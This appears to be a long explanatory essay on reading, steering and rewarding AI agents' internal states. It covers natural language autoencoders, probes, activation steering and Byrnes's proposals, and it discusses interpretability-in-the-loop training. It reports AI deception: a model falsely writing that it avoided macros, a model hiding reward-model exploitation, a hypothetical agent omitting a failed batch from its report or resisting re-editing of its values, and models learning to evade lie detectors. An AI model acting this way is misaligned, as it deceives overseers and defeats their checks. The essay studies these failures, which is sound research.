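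### Putting internal activity into words

A probe detects only what it was built to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to describe a language model's activity in open-ended prose. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a list of activity levels and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and estimates the original numbers. Training rewards both copies when the estimates are close to the originals. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activity.

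Nobody rates these descriptions, so training doesn't directly reward saying what a person would believe. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activity included the idea that the line was a way to mislead one. In another test, an AI auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models and to hide that it did so. With a verbalizer, the auditor could identify the underlying motive even without seeing the training data.

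But the training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true either. They often contain invented details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for recurring themes. A verbalizer is itself a language model, so its descriptions can also include guesses at thoughts that the activity doesn't contain.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how much hidden knowledge these autoencoders bring out. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activity than when it read the text, so it had picked up clues that it couldn't use when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for such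 descriptions to add.

All the measures improved in the first 100 rounds of training. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but by round 500 the descriptions had become less informative about a book's period and the steps behind mathematical answers. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to the reconstructor had replaced those useful to an auditor. Rewarding factual claims made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague, so the researchers used the reward only briefly at the end.

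### Questioning the solar-cell agent

The solar-cell agent has a separate world model that can be probed. In a language model, a probe for the truth may instead detect what the model is about to write, because the same activity carries both. DreamerV3, an existing agent, shows what a separate world model might look like. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes the state of DreamerV3's world model as two lists of numbers, one encoding the agent's history and the other the current image. A probe could read such a state before the value function scores anything.

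The staff could train a probe to read the brightness of the test lamp by setting the lamp to 500 known levels and recording the world model's activity at each one. The probe should then detect the trick with the brighter lamp, however the agent brings it about, because the agent has to represent the light to predict the reading. The probe wouldn't detect a change to the test bench's software, which would need a separate probe.

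The problem of the two reporters comes up again for questions that the staff can't settle by turning a dial. An agent that has worked with the manager for three years has a detailed model of what she believes, and a probe trained on her judgements might pick up that model instead of what the agent knows about the facts. In the vault example, a human simulator would have to build its own model of people, whereas the solar-cell agent already has one that the probe could use.

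The agent's concepts also keep changing. Suppose the brightness probe sounds an alarm when its reading passes 0.5. In the first year, a lamp that is too bright produces a reading of 0.9. In the second year, the agent develops a concept of "spectrum tuning" and mostly uses that to predict the lamp's effects, so the same lamp now produces a reading of 0.3. The alarm doesn't sound, though the agent knows as much as before. The staff could repeat the 500 settings every month, but only for facts they control.

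*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports a modestly encouraging result. A verbalizer built for one language model still worked on lightly retrained versions of it, and its reconstructions got noticeably worse only for the largest model. But three years of discoveries would change the agent far more than light retraining changed those models.

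Putting the agent's activity into words would be harder still. The agent learns to read and talk, so it knows words for many things, but it chooses what to say the same way it chooses other actions. A verbalizer for a language model starts as a copy of that model, so it already has some ability to put the model's activity into words. It also needs a first round of training on summaries of the text behind each activation. Without that training, some early runs turned into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. For the solar-cell agent, the equivalent summaries would describe what people saw on the camera footage. The verbalizer would therefore start out close to a human simulator, and only the reward for reconstruction would push it towards what the agent knows and the staff don't.

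Nobody seems to have tried to elicit hidden knowledge from a reinforcement learner with a learned world model. The nearest experiment is in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), which trained probes on IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes accounted for 85% and 81% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and 97% and 98% of the variation in its position in Pong. Shifting IRIS's activity in the direction a probe had found also changed its predictions, so the model was using what the probe read. This suggests that such agents can have concepts that match ours without learning them from human text. But the ball and the paddle were visible on the screen, so a human simulator would have given the same answers.

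A better test would use a game like Google DeepMind's grid of boxes, in which an agent can block the camera that watches the hole. Researchers could give a Dreamer agent only partial views of the grid, so that its world model had to track hidden boxes. They would train a probe to count the boxes in the hole while the camera had a clear view, then block the camera and check whether the probe's count matched the real number or the number a person watching the screen would believe.

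## Reading and steering the agent's internal states

If the staff can find which activity in the solar-cell agent represents the brightness of its lamp, they can try to change that activity as well as read it. Researchers call such changes *activation steering*. It alters a running network's behaviour without retraining, and it has worked to some extent on language models and small reinforcement learners.

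To build a steering vector, researchers run the network on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as prompts that draw out flattery and prompts that draw out frankness. They average the activity at one layer over each set and subtract:

v = average activity on set A − average activity on set B

When the network processes a new input, they replace its activity *h* at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

and let the computation continue. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the network away from set A. For example, if two units average (4, 1) on set A and (1, 1) on set B, the vector is (3, 0). With α = −0.5, an activity of (2, 5) becomes (0.5, 5), so only the unit that distinguished the two sets changes.

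In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic built such vectors for character traits, including flattery and a tendency to invent facts, and called them persona vectors. They tested two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Subtracting a vector while a model ran reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Adding the vector during further training reduced the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction, which limited the trait and lowered the score less. The vectors were also useful for monitoring, because the distance that further training moved a model along a vector correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the model then showed.

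### A maze agent and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) steered a reinforcement learner that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

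The team recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze, removed the cheese, recorded it again, and subtracted the second recording from the first. They then tested this "cheese vector" in 100 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. Subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the corner attracted the agent when added but had no effect when subtracted.

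The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels at that layer tracked where the cheese was. The layer has 32,768 activations, and setting just one of them, in one of these 11 channels, to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. The network must therefore have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

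Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The agent may still have been attracted to cheese but stopped noticing it. The difference is unimportant in a maze, but it would matter to a laboratory that wanted to remove a desire from an agent.

### Finding a plan and changing it

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a separate world model or any planning code. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.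 When the researchers made the agent wait before moving, the routes became more accurate.

To check that the agent was using these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited. It pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size worked much less often.

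Results were weaker on harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but editing the activity that the probe read changed the agent's next push as intended only 49% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level counted as a success. Another probe predicted the agent's own movements fairly well, but editing with it worked only 7% of the time. Edits that were too strong made the agent act at random. When the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent usually came up with a better one and followed it.

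A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that single channels in the network held the plan, so reading it did not require a probe. Direct edits to the channels for box and agent movements succeeded 88% of the time. The earlier probes had also relied on channels that varied with the plan but did not control it. A laboratory with an accurate probe could therefore still edit something that has little effect on the agent.

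Chess networks look ahead too. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, with the engine's search switched off. In puzzles that Leela solved, a probe read the best move two turns ahead from the network with 92% accuracy. Replacing the network's activity on the square where that later move would land typically reduced the probability of the right first move, for example from 50% to 13%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play.

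But seeing a plan doesn't always reveal what the system will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that "learned priors override look-ahead" in a chess network. An auditor who found an honest plan in the solar-cell agent would still need to know whether that plan would control its behaviour.

These networks learned to plan without being designed to, so their plans could have been anywhere in them. The staff would know from the solar-cell agent's architecture where its plans form. But the researchers could use the game's board to guess that a network would store facts about a square near the part of its activity that represented that square, and they could check every plan against the game's rules. The staff would have no board to guide them, because the solar-cell agent's plans would involve suppliers, software and people's opinions.

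### A belief, a desire or a habit

In 2024, Anthropic amplified Claude's internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question, and when asked about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. Nobody could tell from the architecture alone whether Anthropic had given Claude a false belief, an obsession or a verbal habit. In a brain-like agent, the answer would depend largely on which part its developers edited.

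The failed batch 212, which the solar-cell agent was tempted to leave out of its report, shows the difference. With a 2% chance of discovery, leaving it out was worth 2.6 points and reporting it was worth 1.5.

The staff could steer the *world model* so that discovery seems more likely. If they raise the expected chance to 10%, leaving the batch out is worth only 1 point and the agent reports it. But this works by giving the agent a false belief. The agent might put more effort into hiding things, and every time the staff overlooked something, the world model would learn to correct for the steering vector.

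They could instead steer the *planner* so that the agent rarely thinks of leaving a batch out. This would change a habit, but the agent would still want the furnace time, and a slightly different idea, such as relabelling the batch as a calibration run, could score just as well. The Sokoban agent similarly returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing, because the edits had changed its plan but not what made it prefer one plan to another.

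An edit to the *value function* changes a desire. If the staff give rule-breaking a weight of −2, every plan the agent recognizes as breaking a rule loses 2 points, including plans it hasn't thought of yet, so the staff don't have to foresee each trick. The edit doesn't distort the agent's beliefs. Of the three, this comes closest to what people usually mean by aligning an AI.

### The plan for mediocre alignment

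In 2023, Byrnes proposed using an edit of this kind to give a brain-like AGI its main goal. He called it a plan for mediocre alignment because he hoped only for a future much better than the present, even if it fell far short of the best possible one. In his analogy, a person hears the coolest person they can think of say that the moon is wonderful. If the effect is strong enough, the listener is drawn to anything to do with the moon, from moon trading cards to a career in space travel, and finds the thought of a villain blowing it up awful.

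The developers would first train the AGI normally until it understood a concept such as "human flourishing". They might find the concept by recording which patterns become active in the AGI when somebody in a video says those words. They would have to check that they had found the concept of flourishing and not, for example, the concept of a person talking about flourishing in a video. They would then set the concept's value very high and perhaps set the value of every other concept to zero.

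In Byrnes's toy formula, where the value of a thought is *w · x*, let *c* be the pattern of activity for the concept. The edit replaces the weights *w* with *w + kc*, which raises the value of every thought by

k(c · x)

The term *c · x* measures how strongly the thought activates the concept. If *k* is 100, a thought that scores 1 gains 100 points, and one that scores 0.03 gains 3, the same number it would gain for keeping all the furnace time. Even a slight association with flourishing could therefore decide what the agent does.

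An agent that valued only human flourishing might neglect to recharge its battery, since it would have to work out each time that a flat battery is bad for flourishing. Byrnes suggests letting the agent's old desires fade gradually while the usual learning algorithm gives value to whatever helps with flourishing. The agent would then acquire other desires, and might one day put some of them ahead of flourishing. Byrnes hopes this is unlikely, because in his model a useful step gets less value than the goal it serves.

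### Retargeting a search and choosing from what the agent knows

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar proposal in "Just Retarget the Search" (2022). He expects trained AIs to develop a general-purpose search process that can pursue many goals. Developers would find where the current goal feeds into that process and substitute a better one. The main difference, as Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), is that Byrnes expects programmers to build beliefs and desires as separate parts, whereas Wentworth expects one large learned structure that contains both.

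The Sokoban agent partly supports Wentworth, since it learned to search for plans without being programmed to. But its goal wasn't all represented in one place. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, yet the plan channels did not represent route length. The agent preferred short routes because it extended paths from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and short paths joined up sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Giving such a system a new target would leave its preference for short routes in place, because that preference comes from how it searches.

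Seth Herd, who works with Byrnes, made a more general case in 2024 for selecting goals from what an AI has already learned. Developers can examine a concept the AI has already formed before making it a goal, whereas if they try to produce a goal through rewards, they have to hope the AI learns the one they intended. In Herd's version for a brain-like AGI, the developers ask it to think about doing whatever they tell it to, check as well as they can that it is thinking about that, and strengthen the links from that activity to its value system. He would start with an AGI less capable than a person, in a sealed environment, where the developers could probably try several times.

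Herd concedes that the method could fail if a deceptive AGI got past the checks. For example, the solar-cell agent might hear the request and think about how to look obedient. If the staff then strengthened whatever was active, they would make the agent want to look obedient.

### How later learning changes the edit

A desire inserted by a single edit would fade if rewards kept retraining the value function. Byrnes would therefore also change the learning algorithm so that the inserted desire never fades and no other desire can become as strong.

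The agent might also protect the edit. An agent that wants people to flourish in the distant future has a reason to avoid anything that would make it care less about that. Byrnes considers this tendency strong but not inevitable, because people often welcome changes in what they want. If the staff had selected the wrong concept, however, the agent would have the same reason to resist a second edit.

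According to Byrnes, a concept is a loose bundle of associations that shifts as the agent learns, so the concept can change even if its weight stays fixed. Suppose "human flourishing" consists of four patterns, for health, laughter, friendship and freedom, and the edit gives each a weight of 10. A good life as people know it activates all four at level 1 and scores 40. Later, the agent thinks of a drug that would raise health to 2 and laughter to 3 but leave no friendship or freedom. That future scores 50, so the agent prefers it, even though the weights have not changed since the edit.

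Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When people ask whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. They apply all their moral judgement each time, so the phrase seems to extend sensibly to new cases. An AGI without human social instincts could judge those cases only by the associations it has learned for the phrase.

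One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* disagrees, arguing that Claude models can already reason carefully about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions that must have come from human text and later training. The commenter adds that people also learn much of their morality from their culture. Almost nobody before the 18th century objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day, and few people had anything like utilitarian sympathies until philosophers argued for them. If such ideas can pass from people's beliefs into their desires, the same might happen in an AGI.

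This seems a fair reply to the claim that good judgement requires human instincts, though it is less reassuring about the solar-cell agent. The agent could learn what philosophers think of the drug, and a good enough account might change its concept of flourishing. But the agent would have no reason to prefer that account to a simpler one unless it already valued getting the question right. Byrnes also doubts that language models have faced truly new cases, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

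Other researchers hope to find a goal precise enough that its meaning wouldn't change in new situations. Byrnes considers this possible, but he doesn't know of any concept that would stay precise in every future the AGI might create, be safe to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful against other dangerous AIs.

### Too little reward or too much

Byrnes now sees the 2023 plan as one end of a range. At the other end, rewards keep reshaping the agent's desires until they closely match the reward function, including its mistakes, which leads to specification gaming. If the laboratory stops or limits the reshaping early, the agent has less chance to learn those mistakes, but it may be left with whatever desires it had at the time, and the concepts those desires are attached to may later shift.

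If the agent learned the intended desire before the loopholes, the laboratory could stop training in between. Byrnes expects the reverse order in some important cases, such as learning to seem honest before learning to be honest. He thinks any useful limit on changes to the agent's desires would have to block some changes and allow others.

The plan for mediocre alignment is selective in this sense, because it lets ordinary desires change as long as they stay weaker than the inserted one. Byrnes accepts that this could make the agent less capable, since habits learned from reward save it from working everything out again, but he thinks foresight could make up for much of the loss. The two problems can also occur together. The solar-cell agent might keep a fixed desire for flourishing whose meaning had shifted to something odd, while rewards shaped its weaker desires toward exploiting the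 test bench.

Researchers disagree about how badly a stretched concept would turn out. Some expect the AGI to drift slowly or make philosophical mistakes, while others expect it to plot against people. Byrnes leans towards the worse outcome but calls his view "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it". In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), he wrote that the plan clashes with continuous learning and with concepts that change. He also disliked how alien the AGI's motives would be, since no agent like it has ever existed. He still listed the plan as one of his two rough plans because he had nothing better.

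### How far to rely on interpretability

All these proposals depend on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity means. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, Byrnes said he would love to understand everything an AGI was thinking but was pessimistic about getting there. According to *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, the revised edition of his online series says more about why interpretability is not enough by itself, stressing scale, continual learning and competitive pressure. He has also described a fourth difficulty, which he calls the first-person problem.

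*Scale.* The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters, and researchers still could not label 21 of its channels. A brain-like AGI's world model would be vastly larger, but steering doesn't require understanding all of it. Mini and colleagues redirected the maze agent by changing one number, and the staff might need to find only a few concepts, such as rule-breaking and deception. The risk is that the agent also represents those concepts in places the staff haven't found, as the maze agent did with cheese.

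*Continual learning.* Like the brightness probe, a steering vector would go out of date as the agent formed new concepts. The staff could rebuild their vectors regularly and focus on the parts of the world model that had changed most. Language models could do much of the labelling for concepts that people already have, but not for a kind of defect that only the agent has noticed.

*Competitive pressure.* A company that stops to examine every new concept its agent learns may lose to one that doesn't. Adding a vector takes almost no computation, so steering would hardly slow the agent down. Finding and checking the right vector is expensive. Companies would probably fund that work if it also made their agents more reliable, but that motive gives them no reason to look for problems that don't yet affect customers.

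*The first-person problem.* Developers can find the agent's pattern for other people's honesty by showing it videos of honest people. To find its pattern for "I am being honest", they need to catch it being sincerely honest, but an agent that is honest only to avoid getting caught would behave the same way. Byrnes chose human flourishing as his example partly because developers could look for that pattern without knowing the AGI's motives. They could also look for the honesty pattern early, while the agent is too unskilled to fake sincerity. They would then be relying on a concept of honesty that the agent formed before it was capable of sophisticated deception.

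## Rewarding an agent for what it thinks

If the staff can read the solar-cell agent's thoughts, they could also reward or punish the agent for them. For example, a probe on the world model could give a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the agent is thinking of deceiving the staff, and the reward function could subtract from the reward in proportion. The agent would then lose reward for planning a lie even if no camera or auditor could expose the lie. A behaviorist reward can't do this, because it depends only on what the agent does and what happens afterwards.

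Byrnes has long wanted researchers to study rewards of this kind. Many people in AI safety think developers should never use them.

### The warning

Mowshowitz calls training on the results of interpretability "the most forbidden technique". If developers penalize a language model whenever a deception probe fires, training favours any change to the weights that lowers the penalty. The model could stop thinking about deception or continue in a form the probe doesn't recognize, and either change would lower the penalty equally. In the second case, the developers could no longer rely on the probe to find out what happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on a model's final output and use interpretability only to monitor its thinking.

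Experiments support the warning. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) and *The Obfuscation Atlas* both found that training language models against a lie detector can make them honest, but can also leave them dishonest and undetected.

Byrnes agrees with all of this for language models. His only exception is interpretability thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely.

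### Why a brain-like agent might be different

Byrnes still thinks that rewarding a brain-like agent for what it thinks could work, and he explained why in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026). His argument depends on the agent's world model being separate from its value function.

In the earlier example of the failed batch 212, the agent considers leaving the batch out of the report, and the world model's pattern for deceiving the staff becomes active. The probe detects the pattern, and the reward function subtracts 4 points. The reward is lower than the value function predicted, so the prediction error reduces the weights on all the active patterns, including the one for deception. The next time the agent thinks of leaving out a batch, the value function gives the thought a lower score.

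The world model changes when its predictions are wrong. The agent's lost points don't make that model's picture of the furnace or the staff less accurate, so no gradient from the reward pushes it to represent deception in a way the probe would miss. In a language model, the same weights hold both beliefs and desires, so an update that lowers the penalty can also change the activity the probe reads.

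The argument doesn't depend on who or what reads the agent's thoughts. Byrnes says the reader could be a simple probe or, in principle, a team of people who pause the agent after every thought and study its activity for a week.

### Compassion for a distant friend

Byrnes believes humans evolved to have a reward of this kind. People feel bad when they see a friend suffer, and also when they merely believe that a friend in another country is suffering. In the second case they can't see or hear the suffering, so the belief itself must have triggered the reward signal.

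*Social drives 1*, his essay on sympathy, uses fear of spiders to explain how a genome could arrange this. The genome can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one that detects the belief that a spider is somewhere in the room. If only the value function generalized from the first case to the second, the fear would soon fade, because nothing bad would happen when the person closed their eyes. Byrnes therefore thinks the reward function takes input from one of the Thought Assessors, which learns which thoughts go with visible spiders and then responds to similar thoughts when no spider is in sight. The fear lasts because the reward function delivers actual punishment for those thoughts.

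The same arrangement could help keep the solar-cell agent honest. After the staff stopped checking reports, a probe trained on the lies they had caught could continue to penalize the thought of lying, and so prevent the agent's dislike of lying from fading.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of buttons that harm distant aliens in return for benefits to people. He would press the first, which puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. He would never work his way up to destroying an inhabited planet to get his wife a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever find out. An agent with a behaviorist reward could gradually come to make such a choice, because each small unnoticed violation would make the next one more attractive.

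The biology is disputed. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits and comes naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. An experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college gives Millidge some support. People came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to their own rewards, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. If ordinary learning can produce most of human compassion, compassion is weaker evidence that the brain has a reward function that reads beliefs, though programmers could still build one.

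### The plan that escapes the reading

A week after publishing the argument, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the agent already has two deceptive plans, A and B, and the probe recognizes only A. Reward can't create B by changing the world model. But if the agent happens to try B, it gets more reward than it would from A, and the value function learns to favour B.

For batch 212, a successful omission is worth 3 points in furnace time and an honest report is worth 1.5. If the penalty is 4 times the probe's reading, Plan A, with a reading of 1, earns 3 − 4 = −1, and Plan B, with a reading of 0.1, earns 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. In this example, the agent initially values both plans at 1, and each trial closes half the gap between the value it assigns a plan and what that plan earns.

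| Times the agent has tried each plan | Value of A | Value of B | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.88 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The agent initially prefers honesty to either plan, but after one trial of B it prefers B. If it stumbles on B once in 1,000 reports and files ten reports a day, it has about a 97% chance of finding B within a year. Byrnes adds that the agent could reach B gradually if a plan partway to B earned a little more than A.

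Raising the penalty to 20 times the probe's reading would leave B with only 1 point, less than honesty earns, but the agent would also lose more whenever the probe gave a false alarm. The table also leaves out any connection between the two plans. If both activate a concept of dishonesty to which the value function has learned to assign a low value, the penalties for A make B less attractive too, and the agent may never try B.

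Byrnes still considers this much more promising than the same method in a language model, because the world model has to fit the evidence and reward can't directly change it. But he had always allowed for indirect effects. His essay *Valence & Beliefs* describes someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the top 50, which will update his world model to include that belief. The solar-cell agent could similarly skip the second measurement that would show a cell had failed. It would then report a success without believing that it was lying, and the probe would detect nothing wrong.

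Feelings can also affect what people count as an instance of a concept. Byrnes's example is someone who likes religion, dislikes Scientology, and so says that Scientology isn't really a religion. Similarly, an agent punished for thoughts of deception might come to think that its own convenient omissions don't count as deception.

The separation may be imperfect even in people. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, speculates that reward might directly train some beliefs a little. If beliefs about unpaid taxes were "5% reinforceable", people couldn't convince themselves that they had paid, but they might learn not to check.

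### How people avoid their own sympathy

Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and helping is only one way to get rid of the feeling. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail to respond fully to someone's suffering, and argues that people learn to use all of them. They can think about something else. They can notice the sufferer without really seeing them as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face. They can come to regard the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine.

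Similarly, *When does empathy feel good* reports that people describe empathy as effortful and unpleasant, and avoid it, when researchers remove the outside rewards that usually come with it.

Byrnes gives another example, which he expects to be more controversial. He thinks many autistic adults find innate social reactions, such as the jolt of eye contact, so strong that they unconsciously learn not to trigger them. They still know when somebody is angry, and some become better than average at predicting other people. On this account, their belief that somebody is angry remains accurate but no longer sets off the innate reaction.

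Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people also enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety forces their attention back to the problem, and that love and an interest in other people contribute. If he is right, the laboratory shouldn't expect a single penalty to be enough. It would also need rewards that made the agent want to check closely whether its reports were true.

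### Trying it on language models

Developers have begun to use internal readings in training despite the warning. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) proposed two ways to train a model against probes, partly because this can reward how the model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to invent fewer facts. The team first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims in Gemma's long answers by searching the web, then trained probes on Gemma's activity to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. The reward was these scores multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.

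The reward probes measured the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained, so the model being trained couldn't improve its score merely by changing its own internal activity. This is another way to stop reward from altering the beliefs that a probe measures.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Another 35 came from the model being more careful after corrections were inserted while it was writing, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims. Training therefore helped, but it accounts for only part of the 58% reduction.

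The reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. The model also made as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't just become vague. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, whereas computing the rewards with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000. They acknowledge that longer training might teach a model to get around the probes.

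*The Obfuscation Atlas* also found conditions under which the method works. In a programming task that invited cheating, models stayed honest when the detector's penalty was large enough and a second penalty kept them close enough to the original model.

Neither safeguard would transfer easily to the solar-cell agent. It has no well-behaved original version to stay close to, and a frozen copy of it would soon be out of date. The staff could replace the copy every night, but each new copy would include any changes to the agent's concepts from the day before.

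Probes can also help without supplying a reward. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used them to find the training examples that had taught a model to comply with certain harmful requests. Removing those examples and retraining the model greatly reduced such compliance. The laboratory could similarly screen the agent's experiences before its value function learned from them, but it would have to do so every day.

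### The case for more research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends such work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what people want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on internal activity. Internal readings might show whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. The solar-cell agent's staff need to know this and can't learn it from the agent's reports.

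Nanda also points out that training tends to produce whichever successful behaviour is easiest to learn. The probe has to be very robust if fooling it is the only way to do well at a task, but if honest behaviour also does well, fooling the probe only has to be harder to learn than honesty. This may be why Goodfire's experiment worked, since a model can easily learn to express uncertainty.

His critics want to keep interpretability as an independent test. One commenter argues that companies will use any method that seems to stop cheating unless someone first proves that it hides the cheating, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. Nanda thinks that could work, because one kind of probe may keep working when another fails, but he doesn't yet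 trust any lie detector enough to use it as a test.

He worries most that repeatedly retraining a probe during training could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. The solar-cell agent's probes would need regular retraining because its concepts keep changing. That would be a serious objection in a language model, but retraining should be much safer in an agent whose rewards can't directly alter its world model, so Byrnes's argument matters most for agents that never stop learning.

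### Gradient routing

Developers might be able to build a similar separation into a language model. One commenter on Byrnes's argument suggested using *gradient routing*, which lets a given training signal change only chosen parameters. Ordinary training calculates a gradient *g*, which says how the error would respond to a change in each weight, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing first multiplies the gradient by a mask *m*, a list of ones and zeros:

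new weights = old weights − η(m × g)

Here η is the learning rate, and the multiplication is weight by weight. Suppose a network has four weights, of which the first two store beliefs and the last two store desires. If a probe's penalty produces the gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.6, 0.1), then with the mask (0, 0, 1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the first two weights stay the same and the others change by −0.06 and −0.01.

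A real language model has no such labels. The commenter asks whether developers would have to impose the division during pretraining or could find it afterwards, and whether the model would remain as capable. The probe would also have to read activity at a point that the "desire" weights don't affect, or training those weights would change the reading. Even then, training could change the reading indirectly, because the model's desires influence what it writes, and it reads its own earlier words.

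Goodfire's methods, partly inspired by gradient routing, aim to let developers choose what a model learns from each example. A model trained on arithmetic written in pirate style learns both the arithmetic and the style. Simply blocking the change that corresponds to pirate talk fails, because the model learns it another way. A mask that stopped a penalty from changing a model's beliefs might fail in the same way if the model could store new beliefs among its desires.

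### An experiment on a small agent

Researchers could test Byrnes's argument with a Dreamer agent in Google DeepMind's box game, where an agent can block a camera and then cheat by pushing in a second box. They would train a probe on the agent's world model to detect when the agent is about to cheat, and subtract the probe's output from the reward.

In one group of agents, the world model would learn only by predicting what the agent sees. In a second group, errors in predicting reward and value would also train the world model, as in MuZero. Dreamer is already close to the first design because its planner and value function don't alter its world model, but its world model also learns to predict reward, so the researchers would have to stop reward prediction from training it. A third group would use the first design with a probe that had no effect on reward, to show how much the probe's accuracy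 fell through ordinary learning.

The researchers can tell from the game when an agent has cheated, so they could compare the actual amount of cheating with the probe's readings, then train a new probe to check whether information about cheating was still there. If Byrnes is right, the original probe should stay about as accurate in the first group as in the third, and become less accurate in the second. If it became as inaccurate in the first group as in the second, the indirect routes would matter more than the separation, and there would be little reason left to treat brain-like agents differently.

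To test the correction, the researchers could add a rare way of cheating that the probe scores low, and measure how long each agent takes to find and adopt it. They should also let the agent choose where to look. If it learned to turn away from the hole before the second box went in, it would be acting much like a person who avoids looking at a suffering friend.

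## Proposals from the years before language models

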